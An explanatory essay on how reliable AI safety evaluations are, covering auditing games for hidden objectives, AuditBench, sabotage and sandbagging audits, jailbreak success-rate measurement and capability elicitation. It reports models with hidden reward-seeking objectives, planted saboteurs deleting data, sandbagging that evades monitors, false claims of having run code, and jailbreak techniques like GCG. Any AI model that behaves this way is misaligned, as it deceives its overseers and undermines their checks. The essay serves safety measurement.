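Laboratories check their procedures with a positive control, a sample that should test positive. A lab that tests 90 blood samples for a virus also tests one to which someone has added the virus. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the procedure, and the lab can't trust the other 90 results. A negative control, known to be free of the virus, guards against false alarms. Detecting the virus in one positive control shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't give a detection rate. If the control contains a lot of virus, detecting it is also little evidence that the procedure would detect a weak infection.

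Software engineers adapted the idea in the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed fault seeding. Suppose an engineer plants 100 bugs in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 80 of them, along with 40 natural bugs. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the natural ones too, so the program had about 50 and about ten remain. But the testers could get the same counts if natural bugs were half as easy to find, in which case the program had about 100 and about 60 remain.

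Aircraft inspectors look for cracks in metal parts with ultrasound, dye or electric currents. To measure how well a procedure works, engineers prepare pieces with cracks of known size, mix them with uncracked pieces and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which is which. A common requirement is a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and finding 29 cracks out of 29 is enough to meet it. If the detection rate were 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%, which is below the permitted 5%. With 28 cracks it would be 5.2%, which is too high. In general, finding all of n cracks supports a detection rate of at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence.

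| Result | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% or more |
| 10 of 10 | 74% or more |
| 29 of 29 | 90% or more |
| 59 of 59 | 95% or more |
| 299 of 299 | 99% or more |

A single miss raises the number of cracks needed for the 90% claim from 29 to 46. Even a procedure with a true detection rate of 95% will find all 29 cracks only 23% of the time, so failing to find them all doesn't show that a method is bad.

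The 90% applies only to cracks above a certain size in one kind of part. Size largely determines how hard a crack is to find, so engineers can plot the detection rate against size and state the smallest crack that the procedure finds reliably. They also try to make the planted cracks realistic, since a sawn notch may show up differently from a crack that grew through metal fatigue. Auditors of AI models have no measure of difficulty as good as crack size, and they are only beginning to learn how realistic their planted faults are.

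### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden fault, and another group investigates it without knowing what the fault is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 game with four teams of auditors. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the audited model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed they would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

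The plan gave most teams about three days. They would first look for anything worrying. The organisers would then point out one odd behaviour, ending poems with lines about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. A team succeeded if it traced the behaviour to the supposed preferences of reward models and listed more than 90% of the 52. The table gives the time each team took to make the crucial discovery. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

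| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

Three successes in three tries would support a detection rate of at least 37%, but all three were on one model with one fault. They help predict how other teams would do on that model, but provide hardly any evidence about other faults. The tries also weren't fully separate. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after a member in New York made the discovery before most of the others, in California, had woken up.

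Access to the training data probably decided the outcome. About one in 10,000 documents in the main collection of text discussed the supposed preferences, and all three successful teams solved the game by finding some of these documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary semantic search could find them without using the model. The training data of a real model may contain no description of its faults. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, had no such documents and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. This suggests that audits by outsiders with limited access may miss many faults, though the teams also differed in size and background.

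The game didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often these teams would have reported one that wasn't there.

### Auditors that can play more than once

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that its investigator agent solved the same game in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

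Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling therefore did about as well as four runs with a perfect judge choosing the right answer. If the pool held more than four agents, it probably lost some correct findings before reaching its conclusion. Both measured success rates come from one hidden objective, so they capture variation between runs but not between targets. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results.

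Two other agents faced more varied tests. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures came from a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a detection rate of at least 39% with 95% confidence. A person still had to review the many transcripts it produced, so this result measures the agent and the human reviewer together.

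### AuditBench and its ten guesses

*AuditBench* has far more targets, with 56 models covering 14 behaviours in four versions each. An investigator agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit, the agent gave up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if a language model judged any of them correct.

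Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits (about 37% according to the researchers' blog summary). The best tool, which has a second model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Success rates varied widely between behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Conversation only | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information that users might use to harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with a file of automated test conversations |
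| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with the same kind of file |
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one version only) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with the best tool |

The first row shows that more evidence can make an audit worse. Agents that read summaries of the test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as other agents did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Another tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then admitted to faults they didn't have. Each score therefore measures a tool as used by a particular agent. The agent here ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

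Success also depended on how the model had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and all had then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with the stronger training. In the latter group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of audits of document-trained models, which implies a rate of only about 31% for the other models.

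The overall averages predict success on a new behaviour less precisely than the large number of audits suggests. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, an average over 14 behaviours has a standard error of about 9 points (35/√14), however often the agent repeats the audits. The researchers also used six of the 14 behaviours to develop the tools.

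Allowing ten guesses makes the score higher than it would be with one. If the agent always made ten guesses and at most one was right, a success rate of 35.5% would mean 3.6% of its guesses were right, and 58.0% would mean 5.8%. With a single guess, the agent would score 35.5% if it always put the right answer first when it had one, and 3.6% if it ordered its guesses at random.

A developer with time to check ten leads may not mind this. But an agent told to list guesses will also list them for a sound model. The success rates cover only models with planted behaviours, so they don't show whether anyone could tell that list from one for a faulty model. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may also be true, because the original model had quirks that nobody planted.

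### Audits with sound models mixed in

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit on five models. Three of them sometimes sabotaged the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and nobody had trained them to hide the sabotage. The other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to classify the models.

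The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the sample is too small to estimate error rates precisely. At 95% confidence, the detection rate could be as low as about 37%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

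Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, which sometimes stated their intentions outright. But it left these examples out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report, and they barely changed the average scores. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

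The choice of benign models also affected the result. Both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so two of the saboteurs didn't stand out. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A team led by the UK AI Security Institute went further and chose sound models that would look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do by scoring worse on tests than they are able to. In the main game, two of the five models sandbagged. The other three were sound, but the organisers could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models. They then got 80 more hours and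 permission to retrain the models. This exposed the second sandbagger, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

On faulty models alone, the first attempt would have looked like a detection rate of 50%. An auditor who accuses every model gets 100%.

Retraining did much better at a different aim, restoring the performance of sandbagging models. A single correct demonstration brought every sandbagger up to its full performance. Retraining sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement was weak evidence that a model had been sandbagging. Developers can still use the technique to find out what a model can do if they don't need to know why it scored badly before.

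### From planted faults to natural ones

Developers want to use these results as evidence about natural faults, meaning those that arise by accident during training. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The method finds a certain share of planted faults.
2. Natural faults leave traces that are as easy to find.
3. Natural faults are of the same kinds as planted ones.
4. Natural faults are no better hidden.
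5. So the method finds about the same share of natural faults.

A planted fault may barely show in a model's behaviour, and an auditor who misses such a fault may have made no mistake. Researchers therefore need to check that the fault shows before they count misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for the smaller models that accompany the main AuditBench set. It filtered them by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, and used seven in its experiments.

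The second premise has attracted the most research. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals while both process unrelated web text. The difference alone often revealed what the special training was about. An agent that could see this difference identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified the details over 30 times as well. The traces probably arise because all the training examples concerned one subject, since mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. Natural faults presumably come from much more varied data, so tools that read a model's internals may do worse on them.

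Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found no fixed discount that auditors could apply to correct for planted faults being easier to find. They made 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and matched the models by how often they showed the quirk. Even so, the success of four tools for reading a model's internals varied greatly with how the quirk had been planted. The planting method that made quirks easiest to find differed by quirk and by tool, and the most realistic method often produced quirks that were harder to find.

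Planting a fault can also make it artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that planting one often damages the model. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted fault.) One released model could no longer give any reason for its decisions, so an auditor would learn nothing by asking for one. Across 19 other models, one interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

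They propose checking that a model with a planted fault shows that fault, keeps the original model's abilities, and produces natural-looking answers and internal activity. They also suggest blending the altered model with the original to repair some of the damage. Much like growing fatigue cracks instead of sawing notches, this should make detection rates more trustworthy. But it can't establish that the fault itself resembles a natural one, because the altered model is compared with one that lacks the fault.

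Lack of variety is harder to fix, because researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Methods developed on planted faults can still find behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's conversational agent, for example, found a tendency in Claude 4 that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This finding doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other natural behaviours the agent missed.

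Planted faults vary widely in how well they are concealed. The AuditBench models with the stronger secrecy training confessed on only about 1% to 2% of test prompts, while the saboteurs had no secrecy training. The saboteurs also weren't trained to behave well when they recognised an audit, which may be the most worrying kind of concealment. METR thought earlier planted faults were too easy to trigger. But Taylor and colleagues argue that planted faults may also be better hidden than accidental ones. Their sandbaggers were trained directly to underperform, so they did not need to write out a plan that an auditor could read. A natural sandbagger that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to what the auditors do.

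In AuditBench, tools that helped on one type of model often hurt on another. This weakens the claim, made by some defenders of planted faults, that the faults are good enough for comparing methods even if the detection rates don't carry over to natural faults. AuditBench recommends testing on many types of model, since nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. That is sensible, but it leaves the success rate on natural faults very uncertain. The best tool's rate might be near 85% if a natural fault resembled those in document-trained models and near 31% if it resembled those in the other models.

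Planted faults are easiest to justify as positive controls. An audit that can't catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide is unlikely to catch a careful one, so failing such a test is strong evidence that the audit is inadequate. Passing it rules out the worst failures in the procedure. Treutlein and colleagues claim little more than this, and they list subtle sabotage, models trained to conceal it, and models that recognize audits as future work.

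Another option is to score methods on natural faults that someone has already found through extensive work, much as the makers of pregnancy tests checked them against ultrasound. Kane and colleagues tested a method that retrains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model learns it. Other researchers had already run a large search for prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B misbehave. They found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the effect of full retraining for the false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours.

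The method agreed with the search in all three cases, which is encouraging for a fault that nobody planted. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Faults that a search has already found may also be easier to find than those that remain.

Natural faults that an audit missed are useful too, and at least one case is public. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests aimed at the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. One known miss shows that such audits don't catch everything, but we can't calculate a miss rate without counting all the serious natural faults in audited models, and developers may learn about the ones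 they missed only when something goes wrong.

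## Red teaming and attack success rates

Sometimes a red team only wants to know whether a certain failure is possible, and one success that other people can reproduce is enough to show that it is. If a tester gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, the bank has a leak to fix, even if it took 3,000 attempts.

Sometimes a red team wants to estimate how often attacks succeed. It then reports an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counted as producing the unwanted behaviour. The rate depends on which attacks the team made, so it is only meaningful for a defined population of attacks.

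Even a claim that a failure is possible needs checking. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or bypassed the safeguards meant to block harmful requests. According to the journalist Eduard Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anyone with the exact prompts could try to reproduce the outputs, but no experiment can settle whether general information counts as a failure, because that depends on how people define a successful attack.

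### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, a red team has to specify a threat model with three parts:

- The success criteria determine which answers count as unwanted behaviour.
- The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make and how common each one is.
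- The conditions cover what the attackers know, what they can do and how much they can spend.

The team's test requests are a sample from the goal distribution, and its judge applies the success criteria, often imperfectly.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. A larger sample doesn't help meet either requirement, because it only reduces random error.

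The name "attack success rate" is misleading because most published rates count goals achieved instead of successful attempts. Suppose a team tries five attacks on each of ten goals, making 50 attempts. Attack 1 achieves goals 1 to 4, attack 2 achieves goals 4 and 5, attack 3 achieves goal 6, attack 4 achieves goal 7, and attack 5 never works. The team has achieved seven of the ten goals, a rate of 70%, but only eight of the 50 attempts succeeded, a rate of 16%.

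| What the team counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Goals achieved by the best single attack | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Goals achieved by at least one attack | 7 of 10 (70%) |

"Top-1" refers to the kind of figure in the second row in some papers and the kind in the third row in others. The 40% is probably too high an estimate for new goals, because the team chose the best of its five attacks after seeing how they all did on these ten goals.

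### Counting the best of many attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer and an attacker could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack, 1% and 63%, and both be correct.

The number of attempts also affects how different two systems look. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. The table extends those figures to more attempts, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success.

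| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

An attack on Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely to succeed in one attempt but only 1.3 times as likely in 100 attempts. The figures for 10 and 100 attempts are upper limits, because repeated attempts help less when some requests are much harder than others.

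Researchers have compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG searches for extra text to add to each harmful request. Generation Exploitation, which Huang and colleagues devised, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their own method was more effective.

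GCG ran 500 steps of search on each request and then sampled a single answer. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model then picked the most promising of these, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the 89% success rate could come largely from the number of attempts. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using texts from different steps of its search.

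Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers per request at each setting, on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because successes were spread over more requests. For example, suppose 20 requests in 100 always succeed under a less random setting and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, those 20 succeed 80% of the time and the others 5% of the time. The average success rate is 20% under both settings, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts rises from 20% to 94%.

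A new attack should therefore have to succeed more often than simply repeating the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request but trying the unaltered request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may not reflect a real difference.

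### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

A success rate can also be wrong because the test requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, and some models complied with about half of them at the first attempt. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this may mostly mean that the models answered reasonable questions.

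The judge can introduce a bias too. If α is the true success probability, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then on average

measured rate = d × α + f × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
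| Judge's detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A team that knows the judge's error rates for each system can correct for them by calculating (measured rate − f)/(d − f), which gives 50% for both systems.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

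Teams can use human reviewers to measure how often a judge misses successful attacks, but only if the sample contains some. In tests by the research organisation FAR.AI for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the judge missed 21 of 85 real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers also labelled 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes. That is a good result for the two models, but the judge's detection rate on them remains unknown.

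False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so a system that never fails can seem to fail on many goals if attackers get 100 attempts at each. Rechecking every apparent success prevents most of these errors. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) rechecked apparent successes by a majority vote of three judge models. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five judges to agree.

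The stricter rule misses more real successes. If each judge detects 80% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures, and the judges err independently, a majority of three would detect 90% of real successes and wrongly accept 2.8% of failures. Requiring four of five would reduce wrongly accepted failures to 0.05% but detect only 74% of real successes. Neither rule recovers successes that the original judge missed, because the panel receives only the attempts that judge marked as successful.

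### How much one system's rate can vary

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices can change the result for a single system. ASSERT is a tool that runs an audit from a written specification and reports a compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the system broke none of the rules. They tested GPT-5.5 for deception, which they defined as misleading the user about something that matters, intentionally or not.

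The audit covered six kinds of deception and four kinds of user pressure, with five scenarios for each combination, or 120 in all. Grok 4.3 played the user for up to six turns. GPT-5.5 then judged its own conversations and found 82% of them compliant. The table shows the results when Fogliato and colleagues repeated or changed one part of the process.

| What they repeated or changed | Compliance rate |
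|---|---|
| Repeated the judging of the same conversations | 81% to 83% |
| Repeated the conversations | 82% to 87% |
| Used other judges on the same conversations | 80% to 95% |
| Changed how much evidence the judge needed | About 80% to over 90% |
| Had GPT-5.5 play the user | Over 90% |

The 80% came from Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and the 95% from Grok 4.3. Judges can also give similar rates while flagging different conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave rates two points apart, but of the 120 conversations, both flagged 10 and only one of them flagged another 26.

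The judges also ranked systems differently.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked first when it was the judge. Each may be biased toward its own answers, but three systems are too few to establish that. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 is more reliable because Opus 4.7 did better under all three judges, although its two-point lead under the Grok judge is too small to mean much.

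There were ten rules, and a conversation failed if it broke any that applied, so each extra rule gave the judge another chance to flag a violation by mistake. Splitting the same policy into more rules could therefore lower the compliance rate even if the system stayed the same.

The effect of test design varied across other topics. When Fogliato and colleagues audited how a model responds to people in crisis, changing how the scenarios provoked failures moved the rate by more than 30 points, but for inferring sensitive personal attributes, no change they tried moved it by more than about six. A team therefore has to measure how much these choices affect its own test, and treat a gap between two systems as real only if it is clearly larger than that effect.

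All these rates describe only the conversations that the audit's design produces. Those conversations changed when GPT-5.5 played the user, so the rise to over 90% could mean that the tested model behaved better or that the new user gave it fewer chances to deceive. Running 10,000 conversations would give a more precise rate for the same kind of artificial conversation, but applying that rate to real users would still require an assumption about how the artificial conversations relate to real ones.

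### Why a failed attack depends on the attacker

When a red team fails to break a system, the result depends partly on the team's skill, time and access, and on whether it could adapt its attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The effort required varied, and the table gives the expert time needed. The last two rows come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (2025).

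| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful content and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

A team that allowed one hour per test would probably have broken all of the easier systems and none of the harder ones. It would then have reported the harder systems as unbroken, even though it could have broken them with a few more hours.

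Each time in the first row comes from a single exercise, so luck plays a part. But if both systems had been equally hard to break, and a breakthrough equally likely at any moment, there would have been only about a 2% chance of the later system taking at least 42 times as long. The difference is probably real, though the institute may have chosen these two systems because the difference was so large. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours.

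Attacks are easier when people can download a model's weights, because they can then remove some of its safeguards. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Fixed attacks also become outdated. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers, while one family of fixed attacks almost never worked. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress against the attacks tested, but an attacker facing Astra would look for different ones.

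Automated attackers are cheap to run and can work continuously, but evaluators can't assume they are performing at full capability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on these tasks without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. In July 2026, it tested four models on requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. The headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also limits the good results to the specific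 attacks it ran, so they are compatible with AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is measured. One of FAR.AI's measures divides the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one. If $10,000 of testing finds 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $100 each. However, if they are all variants of one idea, an attacker might spend thousands of dollars before thinking of it. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

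Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't rule out more limited ones, and one of these led to restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government, private and internal teams had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted access to it on learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and says no universal jailbreak was known by 30 June.

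Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Under this scale, the same output can be a serious failure one year and no failure later. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

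Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1. Its clean result for Fable 5 was about universal jailbreaks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### A scope and reliability statement for a red-team exercise

Suppose a firm tests a bank's assistant for two kinds of failure, with a different aim for each.

| | Leaks of other customers' data | Promises of refunds the bank doesn't owe |
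|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether a leak is possible | Estimate how often attacks succeed |
| Success criterion | The test database confirms that the data belong to someone else | The assistant promises a refund that the bank's policy rules out |
| Attackers | Three experienced testers with eight hours each | A script |
| Attacks | Anything the testers choose, adapting as they go | 400 drawn at random from a library of 5,000, with one attempt each |
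| Access | An ordinary customer's account | An ordinary customer's account |
| Result | No leaks | The judge counts 36 successes (9%) |
| Known error rates | Similar teams found 16 of 20 planted leaks | The judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% |

Finding 16 of 20 planted leaks supports a detection rate of at least 60% with 95% confidence. Correcting the 9% for the judge's errors gives (9 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 8%. Sampling error alone puts the true figure between about 5% and 12%, if the judge's error rates are accurate. At 8% per attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once at most 57% of the time. The firm could then write:

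> This statement covers the assistant as it ran on 1 March, including its model, instructions, filters and account tools. Three experienced testers with 24 hours between them and an ordinary customer's access found no leak of another customer's data. Similar teams find about 80% of the leaks that the firm plants (at least 60%, with 95% confidence). The firm has no detection rate for leaks unlike the planted ones, and it did not test what attackers could do with more time or with access to the bank's systems. Attacks from the firm's library obtained an unjustified refund promise in about 8% of single attempts (range 5% to 12%). Someone who makes ten attempts could succeed up to 57% of the time. These figures do not apply to ordinary customers, or to attackers who adapt to the assistant's answers. The bank should repeat the exercise if it changes any part of the assistant, or if someone publishes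 a relevant attack that the testers did not have.

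## Capability evaluations and the performance a test fails to draw out

A red team may fail to break a system that a better team could have broken. Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. A model that fixes a difficult bug can do so under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed at elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has.

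Successes on a test put a lower bound on what a model can do, but failures support an upper bound only if the elicitation would have worked on a model that had the ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. One good prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one, because a prompt that nobody has tried might work.

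### From "it failed our tests" to "it cannot do this"

People often go straight from the failure to the inability. Written out, the argument needs several more premises:

1. The model failed the tasks in the test.
2. A model that used the ability would have passed them.
3. The testers' elicitation would have got the model to use the ability if it had it.
4. Nobody who matters to the conclusion can get more out of the model than the testers did.
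5. So the model can't do this for anyone who matters.

A recorded failure can be a marking error, for instance if an automatic marker accepts only "0.5" and rejects "1/2". A capable model can also fail because the task is broken. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have no correct solution, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that scores 81% has solved nine tenths of the solvable tasks. Taylor and colleagues left a tic-tac-toe test out of their sandbagging game for two models because many runs timed out, and the results could differ significantly from one computer to another.

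The weakest premise is usually that the elicitation would have drawn out the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the elicitation works on 95% of models that have the ability, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. If it works on only half of them, a failure lowers the probability to about 33%. Few evaluators know how often their own methods work on models that have the ability.

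Whether other people could get more out of the model depends on how they can use it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can prevent customers from retraining it, but people who download a model's weights can retrain it as they like. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession excludes abilities that appear only after retraining, so a model could lack a capability by their definition and still exhibit it after one short training run. Users may also have better tools a year after release than the testers had before it.

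### Tools, effort and budgets

The software around a model can almost completely hide an ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize ran the same model in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

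| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
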